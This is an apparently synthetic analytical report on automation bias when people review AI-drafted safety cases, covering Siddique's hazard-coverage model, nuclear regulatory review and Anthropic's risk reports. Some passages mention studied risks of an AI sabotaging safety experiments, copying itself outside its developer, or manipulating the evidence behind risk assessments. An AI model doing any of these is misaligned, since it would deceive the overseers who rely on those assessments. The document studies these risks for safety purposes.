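# Automation bias in the review of AI-drafted safety arguments

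## What reviewers of a safety argument judge, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and have since studied it in medicine, process control and military command. It now matters for AI safety too, because language models can draft all or part of a safety argument, the document in which a developer explains why a system is safe enough to use. People then review the draft, but if it is polished, they may accept choices they would otherwise have challenged about which dangers to cover, what threshold the system must meet and how much evidence is enough.

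### The parts of a safety case

In industries where a failure can kill people, such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, among other things. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular job in a particular setting.

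*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an influential account of safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models. It divides a safety case into objectives, argument, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model. The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, show that the objective is met. The sketch uses an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities fall below a list of red lines. The evidence includes test results, reports by outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a record of the expert consultation used to set the red lines. The scope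 is the set of conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tooling. Once the model exceeds what the case allows for, the developer has to write a new one.

A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument. It has to start from the presumption that the system is unsafe and explain why the results are good enough. Authors can skip that explanation without meaning to. Feakins and colleagues point to one published AI safety argument in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument between the two. The reader has to supply the missing step, or may not notice that it is missing.

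People wrote bad safety cases long before language models existed. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and some critics hold that the format gives false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this. Any harm from AI drafts therefore has to be measured against safety cases written without AI, which are imperfect and whose quality is poorly measured.

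### Who writes one, who reviews it and what it decides

In the standard process, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external assessor reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a go or no-go decision, typically about whether to deploy the system. This report uses "assessor" and "reviewer" interchangeably for a person who reviews a safety case and advises or decides whether to accept it. Deployment includes use inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for developers' safety teams, notes that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require reports on the risks of internal use.

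AI companies only partly follow this pattern. Twelve published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but a framework is a company-wide plan for managing risk, whereas a safety case concerns a particular system. The Risk Reports from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are closer to safety cases. Anthropic issued the first in February 2026 to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given what they can do and the measures in place to contain them.

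Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board learns of the decision afterwards, unless the case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway. In that case, the board must also approve the report. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so the decision covers more than whether the models are safe enough.

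Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims they dispute, and what would reduce the risk further. The policy guarantees outside review only in certain cases, mainly when a report covers models above a set capability level and the public version omits important information.

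A reviewer of a safety argument has to judge both whether the conclusion is right and whether the argument establishes it, and the answers can differ. Anthropic revised a 2025 pilot risk report over several rounds with an internal stress-testing team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Both reviewers saw evidence that was not in the report, and both endorsed the stated level of risk while doubting some of the argument and evidence for it. METR (2026) found that the February 2026 Risk Report's section on risks from automated research and development did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to change the public text.

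### The judgements inside a draft

Some of what an assessor has to judge is easy to miss. An embedded judgement is a choice that a text makes without arguing for it. Here is an invented AI draft about a language model called M:

> Model M cannot complete damaging long tasks on its own. It completed 12 of 60 test tasks (20%) with one unaided attempt at each, well below the 50% level of concern. The 60 tasks cover enough to support this conclusion.

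An assessor can check from the test log that M completed 12 tasks, and that 12 is 20% of 60. The rest of the passage depends on three choices. The first is the framing, which is the set of hazards, users, conditions and claims the argument covers. Here it is limited to one unaided attempt per task. The second is the threshold, the value or condition at which a result counts as acceptable or as cause for concern, which here is 50%. The third is the sufficiency judgement in the last sentence, a statement that the evidence, here 60 tasks, is enough to support the claim.

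All of these choices may be sound. They count as embedded because the draft gives no reasons for them, and a safety case should justify its choices. Buhl and colleagues require the developer to justify its capability thresholds, and the red lines in their own sketch can be traced to the expert consultation. "The 50% level of concern" has no traceable source, though the word "the" makes it sound as if somebody had settled the figure elsewhere.

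Real risk reports depend on the same kinds of choices, and the consequences can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news article on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, describes a framing that failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, rather than the "very low" it originally published.

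The same article shows how much can depend on the wording of a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, the company found that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but an assessor who takes the threshold as given will see only that the models fell short of it. METR's objection to the February report was about sufficiency.

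### Automation bias and the errors it produces

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety review, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong machine advice despite available contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Suppose that nine test runs crashed before the model under test could start, and that the log attached to an AI draft records the crashes. If the draft states that every run finished, an assessor who has the log but accepts the statement makes a commission error. If the draft leaves out the crashes, an assessor who sees no warning and never opens the log makes an omission error.

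Embedded judgements can lead to either commission or omission errors. A threshold or a sufficiency judgement is written in the argument, where an assessor can at least see it, so accepting a bad one is closer to a commission error. Much of a framing's effect comes from what it leaves out, so the risk there is an omission error.

Two related terms describe how people come to make these errors. Complacency means monitoring a machine less as it proves reliable, and it builds up over time. Stein argues that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do its worst damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure or verdict on a person's own later estimate, and it can happen on a first reading. An assessor who sees "50%" before thinking about thresholds may argue for 40% and never consider 5%. The result is overreliance, which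 means accepting machine output that one should have rejected.

Overreliance can be measured only on wrong advice, because accepting right advice is not a mistake. Suppose a machine produces 100 findings, of which 90 are right. One assessor checks them all, accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another checks nothing and rejects ten at random, on average nine right findings and one wrong one. Both agree with the machine 90% of the time, but the first accepts none of the wrong findings and the second accepts, on average, nine of the ten. A high rate of agreement may only mean that the machine is usually right.

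Averages mislead for the same reason. In a randomised study of American clinicians that Stein describes, accurate AI help raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased help lowered it by 11.3 points. A single pooled figure would obscure this difference. Some medical studies also record the clinician's answer before showing the machine's advice, so they can count the right answers that became wrong afterwards. This comes closer to showing that the advice caused the errors.

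Assessors' judgements of safety arguments are harder to score than diagnoses. A diagnosis can be checked against whether the patient has the disease, but there is no established correct answer to whether 60 tasks are enough. An experimenter would have to plant a flaw in a draft, or have experts agree beforehand that some judgement in it is indefensible, and then count the assessors who accept it. Their verdicts still wouldn't distinguish an assessor who thought hard about the 50% threshold and accepted it from one who never noticed it.

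The concept also calls for some caution because it comes from cockpit research, in which pilots in simulators followed wrong automated recommendations despite other evidence in front of them. The automation advised on the state of the aircraft, and a pilot might have seconds to respond. Stein deals with slower work, but the AI still assists the reviewer, through summaries, conformance checks and warning flags. An AI-drafted safety argument is itself what the assessor reviews. It comes from a developer whose claims the assessor is supposed to doubt, and the assessor may have a month to read it. The definition of automation bias does not settle whether people would defer to such a text much as they defer to an alarm, or treat it like any other submission from an interested party.

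### What developers have disclosed about AI-written safety reports

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have disclosed using a language model to draft any part of a published safety report. Anthropic has internal experts draft its Risk Reports, but it is unclear how much of the wording they take from a model.

Developers have been more open about using AI to produce evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety and capability report that accompanies the model's release, describes a test of whether the model behaves as the company's published principles intend. One language model constructed the test scenarios, and another, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 1,000 of the resulting transcripts on 15 dimensions. Anthropic cautions that the scores may reflect the scoring model's biases, though it does not think this explains much of the new model's strong results.

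The inquiry into the missing bioweapon filters also relied on a model. According to The Next Web, contractors had generated around 133 million exchanges, far more than staff could read. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every human turn, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is a sensible way to search so many exchanges, but it makes an omission error possible, because staff would not have read a harmful exchange that the screening missed.

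AI has also reviewed a safety report. For the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model produced its review in 24 minutes. It rated the assessment candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The assessment relied on a mechanism for excluding data that had failed repeatedly. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair, conceded that the first two deserved more detail, and published both the report and the review.

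Here the AI is reviewing rather than drafting, and its criticisms are the kind one would want from a human assessor. But anyone who now reviews the August report starts out knowing the AI's verdict, "largely faithful". That is much closer to the classic setting for automation bias than reviewing an AI draft is.

In its recommendations for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The company asks for very high standards of proof in that situation.

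Disclosure also matters because an assessor who does not know that a model wrote a passage cannot defer to it on the ground that a machine produced it. Any influence the passage has must then come from the text itself, for instance from its fluency (how easy it is to read and take in, whether or not it is true).

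## The view that AI drafts narrow what reviewers look for

One view holds that the main harm of an AI draft is that its readers never think about what it leaves out, so checking the text carefully gives little protection. Even an assessor who distrusts the draft can spend the whole review on the matters it contains. Two 2026 papers argue for this view. Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (March 2026) builds a mathematical model of engineers who review AI-written hazard analyses for robots, vehicles and medical devices. Stein looks at nuclear regulators who might work with AI for months or years.

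Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the narrowing of human reasoning caused by an AI-generated safety analysis. The worrying case is a plausible list of hazards that contains no mistakes but leaves some hazards out. Standards for AI tools tend to treat outputs as right or wrong and focus on whether people catch the wrong ones. An incomplete list of true hazards passes that test, even though everyone who works from it may be less likely to notice the gaps.

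Engineers already tend to work from such lists. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast-growing literature on using language models to carry out established methods of hazard analysis. The model provides a broad range of hazards for the engineer to judge. On Siddique's account, working this way narrows the range of hazards the engineer considers.

### Four ways a draft can narrow a review

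In the invented draft discussed earlier, model M completed 12 of 60 tasks with one unaided attempt at each. An assessor who starts from this draft will probably ask whether the tasks were hard enough and whether 12 is the right count. An assessor who starts from a blank page might first ask what M can do with ten attempts, or with a person helping it. Siddique calls this scope framing, meaning that readers adopt the draft's division of the problem and search within it.

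*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies safety-engineering methods to the use of frontier AI inside companies. Its analysts had a language model propose scenarios in which things go wrong, and they warn that such help can skew which scenarios get considered, though they did not measure this effect. They present their results as candidates, not as a complete list.

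*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) measured something similar in an experiment where designers sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Those who saw AI-generated images stuck more closely to a limited set of ideas than the other participants did, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the baseline group. Sketching avatars is very different from hazard analysis, where the analyst can rely on a system description and an established method. Examples can also prompt new ideas. *Privy* (2025) describes a tool that helps practitioners foresee privacy risks in AI products. Some users worried that the model's suggestions would bias them, but one read the model's list of unintended uses and thought of another.

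The second mechanism is about attention. Reviewers have to trace every claim in a draft and check every number, which can take up all the time available. None of this work leads them to a hazard that the draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about AI-written legal documents. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but can only discover that a controlling case is missing by redoing the research.

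If AI drafts narrow what reviewers look for, reviewers should catch errors on the page more often than omissions. The one relevant result here does not show that difference. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted flaws. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This result may not apply to long safety cases, because an assessor has more text to check and a less settled idea of what belongs in it than a physician reviewing a short message to a patient.

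A draft can also make reviewers doubt their own ideas. An assessor may think of a hazard that the draft lacks, but drop it on the assumption that an AI that listed forty others would have included this one if it were important. Siddique assumes that engineers keep about 70% of such findings. That figure is a guess, but the process is recognisably similar to the omission error.

The last mechanism is shorter schedules. When an AI produces a preliminary analysis in minutes, managers can reasonably allow less time. Any loss of quality isn't visible in the finished document, so they may cut the schedule again, a pattern Siddique calls a ratchet.

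The American nuclear industry shows where the pressure could come from. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had converted an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting its rules as part of a push to approve new reactors within 18 months. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports an NRC official's statement that AI is already shortening reviews. None of this establishes that reviewers now miss more. Faster drafting and searching could also leave experts more time for the hard questions, if the hours saved go to them.

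### What the formula gives

Siddique's model shows how these effects could combine. Imagine that a system has a fixed set of hazards. The AI's draft contains any given hazard with probability q_AI, and a person working alone would find it with probability q_h. There are two ways for a hazard to end up in the reviewed analysis:

- The AI finds it and the reviewer keeps it. The model assumes that reviewers keep every correct finding, so this contributes q_AI.
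- The AI misses it, which has probability 1 − q_AI, and the reviewer finds it anyway. A reviewer who had not seen the draft would do so with probability q_h. One who has read it keeps only a share a of that ability, so the probability is a·q_h.

Adding the two gives the share of hazards that the reviewed analysis contains:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI)·a·q_h

The share a is the product of four numbers, one for each mechanism. Siddique supposes that scope framing leaves 80% of the possible failures within the reviewer's reach, that 30% of the effort remains for open-ended search, that reviewers keep 70% of the findings the AI lacks, and that they get 60% of the normal time (24 hours, say, instead of 40). The product, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, is about 0.10, so the reviewer would keep about a tenth of the ability to find what the AI missed.

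If q_h is 0.85 and q_AI is 0.65, then Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 0.68. The person and the AI together find about 68 of every 100 hazards, 65 of which were already in the draft, whereas the person alone would have found 85. If the draft had not reduced the reviewer's ability to find the hazards it missed (a = 1), the two together would have found about 95.

Most of the loss in Q comes from attention. When the four factors are applied in order, Q falls from 0.95 to 0.89 with scope framing, then to 0.72 with attention, 0.70 with doubt and 0.68 with the shorter schedule. The exact split depends on the order, but the attention factor, 0.3, is by far the smallest of the four.

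The conclusion also holds with less severe numbers. For review to match the unaided person, a has to be at least (0.85 − 0.65) / (0.35 × 0.85), or about 0.67. If the four mechanisms were equally strong, each would have to leave at least 91% of the reviewer's ability intact, so four losses of 10% would be enough to make reviewing the AI draft less effective than working unaided. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because four small losses that multiply are much harder to rule out than a loss of nine-tenths of the reviewer's ability.

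One can also hold *a* at 0.10 and calculate the break-even ability, which is how good the AI must be for a person reviewing its draft to do as well as that person working alone. The paper gives 0.74, but its own formula gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.85), or about 0.84. (An answer of 0.74 would require *a* to be about 0.5.) The corrected figure strengthens Siddique's case, since the AI must be almost as good as the person to break even.

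But the result also depends heavily on q_AI. In this model, if the AI finds more hazards than the person would alone, the result is never worse than unaided work, however little the reviewer contributes. The value of 0.65 for q_AI is an assumption, and AI systems have been improving quickly. An advocate of AI drafting could accept the formula and reply that the AI will soon be good enough. However, the human review would then add almost nothing, and a developer could no longer present it as an independent check.

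### Other ways of dividing the work

Siddique calls the arrangement in which an AI drafts and people review "serial dependency". The paper compares it with three alternatives, using the same abilities for the person and the AI.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI drafts the analysis and people review it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | People and the AI work separately, then combine their findings | 88% |
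| Tool augmentation | People do all the safety reasoning; the AI formats, cross-references and fills in templates | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person completes an analysis first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

In independent analysis, people don't see the AI's findings until they have finished their own search. The remaining risk is that people and the AI miss the same hazards, which Siddique assumes happens with 12% of them. Tool augmentation scores just below the unaided person's 85% because some tasks that look clerical involve safety judgements, but it is assumed to save 30% of the time spent on auxiliary work.

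Human-initiated exploration scores best because it preserves the person's 85% and lets the AI add to it, though only by about five percentage points. The AI would find 65% of what the person missed if it searched freely, but Siddique assumes that it anchors on the person's analysis too and loses 30% of that ability, and that the person accepts only 70% of its suggestions.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the 88% for independent analysis is calculated for three human reviewers and the 68% for serial dependency is calculated for one. The formulas give 84% and 68% with one reviewer each, and 88% and 73% with three each. Independent analysis still gives the higher figure, but one person and an AI working separately no longer do better than one person alone.

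The 90% figure has a similar weakness, because Siddique writes that shorter schedules also affect the initial human analysis but leaves this effect out of the formula. If the person lost the same 40% as in serial dependency, the result would be about 67%, no better than reviewing an AI draft. A manager who adopts the human-first order but halves the time for it should not expect the claimed benefit.

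### How much weight the model can bear

The main limitation, which Siddique acknowledges, is that the values are illustrative. Nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and there is no standard method for doing so. Siddique chose them to fit the wider research on automation bias, including the clinical and cockpit studies that Stein also cites. The 68% is therefore an example of the effect the mechanisms could have, not an estimate of their actual effect.

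Some of the simplifications in Siddique's formula have little effect on its result. For example, the formula treats ability as proportional to effort, so a reviewer with 18% of the usual time for open-ended search (30% of 60%) finds 18% of the usual number of hazards. In practice, people tend to find the easy ones early. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, models checking as a search in which each extra minute brings a smaller return. By that rule, a person who finds 85% of hazards with full time would find 29% with 18% of the time, rather than 15%. Making this change to Siddique's formula raises the result only from 68% to 71%.

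The formula makes other simplifications that could push the result in either direction. It ignores the possibility that a reviewer wrongly strikes out a real hazard or wastes hours on false ones. It also assumes that people can find the hazards an AI misses as easily as any others. Those hazards may be harder to find because they are obscure to everyone, or easier because the AI lacked some knowledge of the site or the users that any experienced engineer has.

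The baseline is a bigger problem for an outside assessor. Siddique compares reviewing an AI draft with doing the analysis from scratch. An engineer on the developer's team can choose between the two, but an assessor rarely can. Assessors review a text somebody else wrote, and a human author's text has a framing too. Suppose a human draft contains 85% of the hazards and narrows what its reader looks for as much as an AI draft does. The formula then gives 86% after review, against 68% for the AI draft, and the whole difference comes from the quality of the drafts.

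Anyone who holds this view must therefore explain why AI drafts in particular would narrow what reviewers look for. One reason is the shortened schedule, since no human author works fast enough to cause it. Another is that many organisations may use the same few models. Stein warns of common-cause errors, which reviewers cannot see if they look at conclusions one at a time. Ten human authors will probably leave out different things, and an assessor who reads all ten safety cases may notice. If one model drafts all ten, the same gap may appear in each, and the assessor may come to see it as normal.

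Siddique makes a point about assessors that applies well to AI safety. An assessor cannot tell from a hazard table alone whether engineers thought hard about it or merely tidied up the AI's answers, because the two kinds of table can look identical. Siddique wants assessors to ask which arrangement of engineers and AI the developer used for each part of the analysis, what evidence shows that the AI was good enough for that part, and where the safety claims came from. If developers did not disclose this information, assessors would have to ask for it.

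The model also covers only framing, one of the three kinds of embedded judgement, because it counts hazards found. A reviewer's hazards can be added to the AI's list, but an assessor who thinks 50% is the wrong level of concern for model M has to replace that threshold, and one who fails to object leaves a bad threshold in force. Modelling this would require the probability that an assessor rejects a bad threshold and the probability that they reject a good one. The same applies to the statement that 60 tasks are enough. Anchoring might well affect both judgements, but Siddique's arithmetic provides no evidence about either.

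Reviewers of AI drafts have not always behaved as this view predicts. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Idaho National Laboratory in which a tool built on GPT-4o drafted one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter objected to safety systems that belonged to other types of reactor and to a power rating far too high for this one. One also challenged an omission and the framing, complaining that the document lacked quantitative design parameters and did not make clear where the system's boundaries lay. The analysts still expected the draft to cut writing time by about half.

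The trial shows that an AI draft does not automatically narrow what expert readers look for, but it is weak evidence beyond that. The team planted no gaps in the draft, so nobody knows what the analysts missed, and there was no human draft for comparison. The chapter was also visibly rough, with leftover instructions and remarks in the first person ("Probably shouldn't use I statements", one reviewer wrote), which puts any reader on guard. The view is about drafts without obvious flaws, and newer models did better in the same project's tests.

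Lijo offers a simpler explanation of poor review, which is that reviewers may do less because they believe the draft is better than it is. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the drafter's true error rate. When it was told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs. It missed these errors only because it checked less. One AI model with explicit instructions about costs is a poor stand-in for a human assessor, and the errors were all in figures the briefs stated, not in what they left out. Still, the two explanations call for different remedies. If Lijo's applies to people, accurate information about error rates should restore most of the checking. If Siddique is right about scope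 framing, a reviewer who knows the error rate and works just as hard will still search in the wrong place.

### When review takes months

Most research on automation bias concerns decisions people make in seconds or minutes. Assessors read safety cases at a pace closer to that of nuclear regulation, where a technical review can take months and a licensing proceeding can take years. Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation, expects the slower pace to remove some risks and create others.

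Deliberation protects reviewers in several ways. It spares them the acute time pressure that encourages quick, intuitive judgement. In one set of experiments that Stein cites, time pressure made people more sensitive to how a choice was framed when they stood to lose something, but had little effect on choices that involved only gains. Nuclear submissions also pass through several layers of review, from staff analysis to management and sometimes public comment, and each layer can catch what an earlier one missed. Regulators must also write down their reasons, which makes them engage with the evidence and leaves a record that others can challenge.

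These safeguards work only if reviewers think for themselves. A reviewer who copies the AI's reasoning into the record satisfies the documentation rule but gains nothing from it. Multiple rounds of review have the same weakness when every reviewer starts from the same draft. If the first draft of an Anthropic risk report leaves out a group of users, each round may test the same incomplete list. The February report, which overlooked the contractors' platforms, shows that this can happen, though nothing suggests that a language model caused the omission.

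Stein's first concern is habituation. An institution would soon abandon an AI that was often wrong, so the danger comes from one that is reliable enough to trust. Over months or years, reviewers may come to treat the lack of a warning from it as evidence that there is no problem. In Siddique's terms, a falls as q_AI rises. Suppose that an AI finds 65% of the hazards and its wary reviewers keep 67% of their ability (a = 0.67), which gives the break-even result of 85%. The AI then improves to 75%, the reviewers relax, and a drops to 0.2. Together they now find 79%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a better AI could lead to a worse analysis. Siddique's formula cannot produce that result while a stays fixed.

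Long submissions bring a second risk, which Stein calls cognitive offloading. Few people can take in all of a large technical file, so reviewers may be tempted to let an AI check it for completeness and accept the answer. Delegating this check is especially risky for embedded judgements, because an assessor cannot confirm completeness by reading only what is in the file, and an AI that checks the file against its stated scope will not detect that the scope is too small.

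Staff who no longer carry out routine checks and preliminary analyses may also lose the fluency they need to judge an AI's version of them. Managers might not notice, because the organisation could go on completing as many reviews as before. Stein illustrates how training shapes oversight with a case from the Iraq war in 2003, when American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system's automatic classification of targets, and found that training had put too little emphasis on verifying it independently. Those crews had only moments to decide, whereas assessors have longer, but the case is still relevant because the failure began long before the decision, in how the organisation had prepared its people.

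The remaining risk is diffusion of responsibility, in which each reviewer may assume that somebody else has checked the AI's work. Stein reports an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. This counts against adding reviewers as a remedy. Siddique's formula gives 68% for one reviewer and 73% for three, but the figure for three applies only if they search independently. If each relies on the others, the true figure is closer to 68%.

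Stein presents all this as a prediction, because regulators have barely begun to work this way. That was still true in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* that the NRC's latest inventory of AI uses had four entries, including Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot assistant, and that the agency was still exploring how AI might help with licensing.

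The risks may also develop differently at AI companies. People take time to habituate to a consistently reliable tool, but developers replace their models every few months and have published few risk reports. Assessors who have learned where one model's drafts tend to fall short may also look in the wrong places when its successor writes the next one. Siddique conjectures that the shadow is strongest when an AI is new, weakens as engineers learn to compensate, and perhaps returns as they grow complacent. If so, a trial that tests reviewers only once, in the middle of this cycle, could find little narrowing and give false reassurance.

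## The view that AI drafting weakens understanding

Siddique's argument would be much weaker if AI drafts came to include every hazard, but AI drafting could still weaken understanding. People learn how the system behaves, what the evidence can support and where the reasoning is weak by building a safety argument, and they may learn much less from receiving a finished one. Even a completely correct draft could therefore leave nobody able to defend the decision, or to say what should change when the model or its users change.

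### Useful and wasteful struggle

Much of this argument comes from Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has written about safety cases since the 1990s and also builds tools to automate them. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes three kinds of struggle with assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. Some people produce a good case because they struggle, some produce a good case despite struggling, and some struggle and produce a bad one.

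In the case of the invented draft about model M, working out whether the 60 test tasks resemble the jobs M could do in practice is a useful struggle, because it teaches a person what the 20% score means. Copying 60 results into a table is mostly wasted effort, and an AI could easily take it over. But the two are hard to tell apart in advance. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". For instance, a person who cannot fit two results into one column may discover that the tests measured different things.

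Bloomfield also asks, twice, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?", and leaves the question open. The rest of the talk suggests a reason: an uneven report can show where its writers had difficulty, which gives a reader some idea of what they understood and what to question them about. But flaws are useful in this way only if they come from people's own thinking. The AI-written reactor chapter in the Idaho trial was rough too, but its flaws revealed nothing about what any engineer understood.

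Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, bases the argument on the principle in British nuclear regulation that a site's operator must demonstrate that they both understand and control its hazards. Operators do this through the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, add that a good case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system. Once a model can write the case, a good case is no longer sufficient evidence of that understanding.

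This view takes its definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, for whom a person understands a topic when they can use what they know to reason, explain and act, not merely recite it. People are poor judges of their own understanding. They believe they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Bloomfield fears that reviewers will mistake a draft's fluency, and their own familiarity with it, for an understanding of the argument.

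The gap may do no visible harm for a long time. *Understanding* takes the term "epistemic debt" from research on programming, where it means that people can produce more and more without gaining the knowledge they would need to correct it. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a paper on software maintenance, places the harm at the moment when something fails and the repair requires reasoning that nobody on hand can do. For a safety case, such a failure might resemble Anthropic's discovery that its bioweapon filters had not run on the contractors' platforms, after which somebody has to know which of the old conclusions depended on the filters.

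Bloomfield is not opposed to automation. One of the tools assembles the structure of a case from reusable theories about how to break claims down, in the hope that reviewers can concentrate on whether the theories are valid. The same paper lists reasons why this might not work. Checking a theory may be as demanding as reviewing the whole case. Reviewers who start from a finished structure may lose the discussion, challenge and unexpected insights that come from working through an argument together. The resulting case may also be internally consistent but have little to do with how people actually operate the system.

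### What people learn by building a case

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic produced its 2025 pilot risk report, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by tampering with safety experiments or copying itself outside the company. The analysis took about six months and filled 60 pages.

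The team had expected to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to commit it, and that staff would catch it in time. None was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do considerable harm. The evidence about the model's intentions could not rule out rare lapses. And Bowman thought no frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed for a convincing argument from monitoring. The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, defended a few dozen smaller claims, and wrote a couple of pages on how the claims applied to each pathway. It revised the list until it was reasonably confident that ruling out those nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

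The framing therefore came from doing the work. A model asked for a draft on the first day might well have written up the three arguments, which were already popular among researchers, and the draft could have looked respectable. Anthropic's staff had worked on such cases for more than two years, with detailed exercises about hypothetical models, before a real deployment changed their focus.

Most of the months went on finding out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This took conversations with hundreds of people. The work also uncovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine pathways.

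This is good evidence that people learn a great deal by building a case, but not that they have to build one to learn it. An AI with access to a company's code and messages, such as the Claude instance that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report, might find the permissions problem in minutes and explain it to the team. Bowman would also like future reports to take much less time. It is hard to say how much of the knowledge from those conversations the people responsible would gain by reading it in a draft.

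### Writing a case and supervising one

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argue in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that supervising an AI's draft is a different task from writing one, and that nobody yet knows how well people do it. A company cannot justify switching to AI drafting by pointing out that human authors make mistakes, because what matters is how well the whole arrangement performs, including the people who now oversee the draft. The studies Graydon and Lehman surveyed compared only the output of language models.

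Graydon and Lehman also regard thinking as the part of a safety argument that takes the most effort. If so, a company that automates the writing may save little more than typing, while making the necessary thinking harder to do well and easier to skip. Their low opinion of language models, which they describe as indifferent to truth, has become dated since 2025, but their point about supervision does not depend on it. A more capable model may make the supervisor's task harder, because its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler.

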